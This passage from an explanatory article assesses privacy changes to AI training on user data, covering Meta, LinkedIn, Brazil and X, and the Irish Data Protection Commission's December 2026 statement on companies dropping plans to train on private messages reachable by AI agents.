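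A fair way to judge the changes is by whether they protect a user who does nothing. A clearer notice, a longer deadline and an easier form help only people who notice them, and about four in ten German users remembered Meta's messages. By that standard, noyb's criticism of the Meta case is largely right, because Meta still trains by default on the old public posts of people who miss the notice, though its filters and de-identification give them some protection.

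The criticism applies less to the other cases. LinkedIn's members benefited from the smaller dataset and the filter for trade union content without doing anything. Teenagers in Brazil didn't have to find a form, and X's undertaking covered people who never opened the settings.

On 4 December 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission announced in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026) that several companies had dropped plans to train on private messages and e-mails that AI agents could reach through users' accounts. It said that training on private communications "is not compliant with the GDPR", a much firmer position than it had taken on public posts. The companies' commitments protect people who have never used an agent but have written to someone who does. An opt-out could hardly have helped them, because they would seldom know that an agent had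 read their message.

The regulator didn't name the companies or publish their commitments, so users can't check a particular notice against them. It had also secured promises from several companies not to train on special category data, but was still discussing this and other issues. It ended by reminding people of their right to opt out and encouraging them to read the companies' policies.
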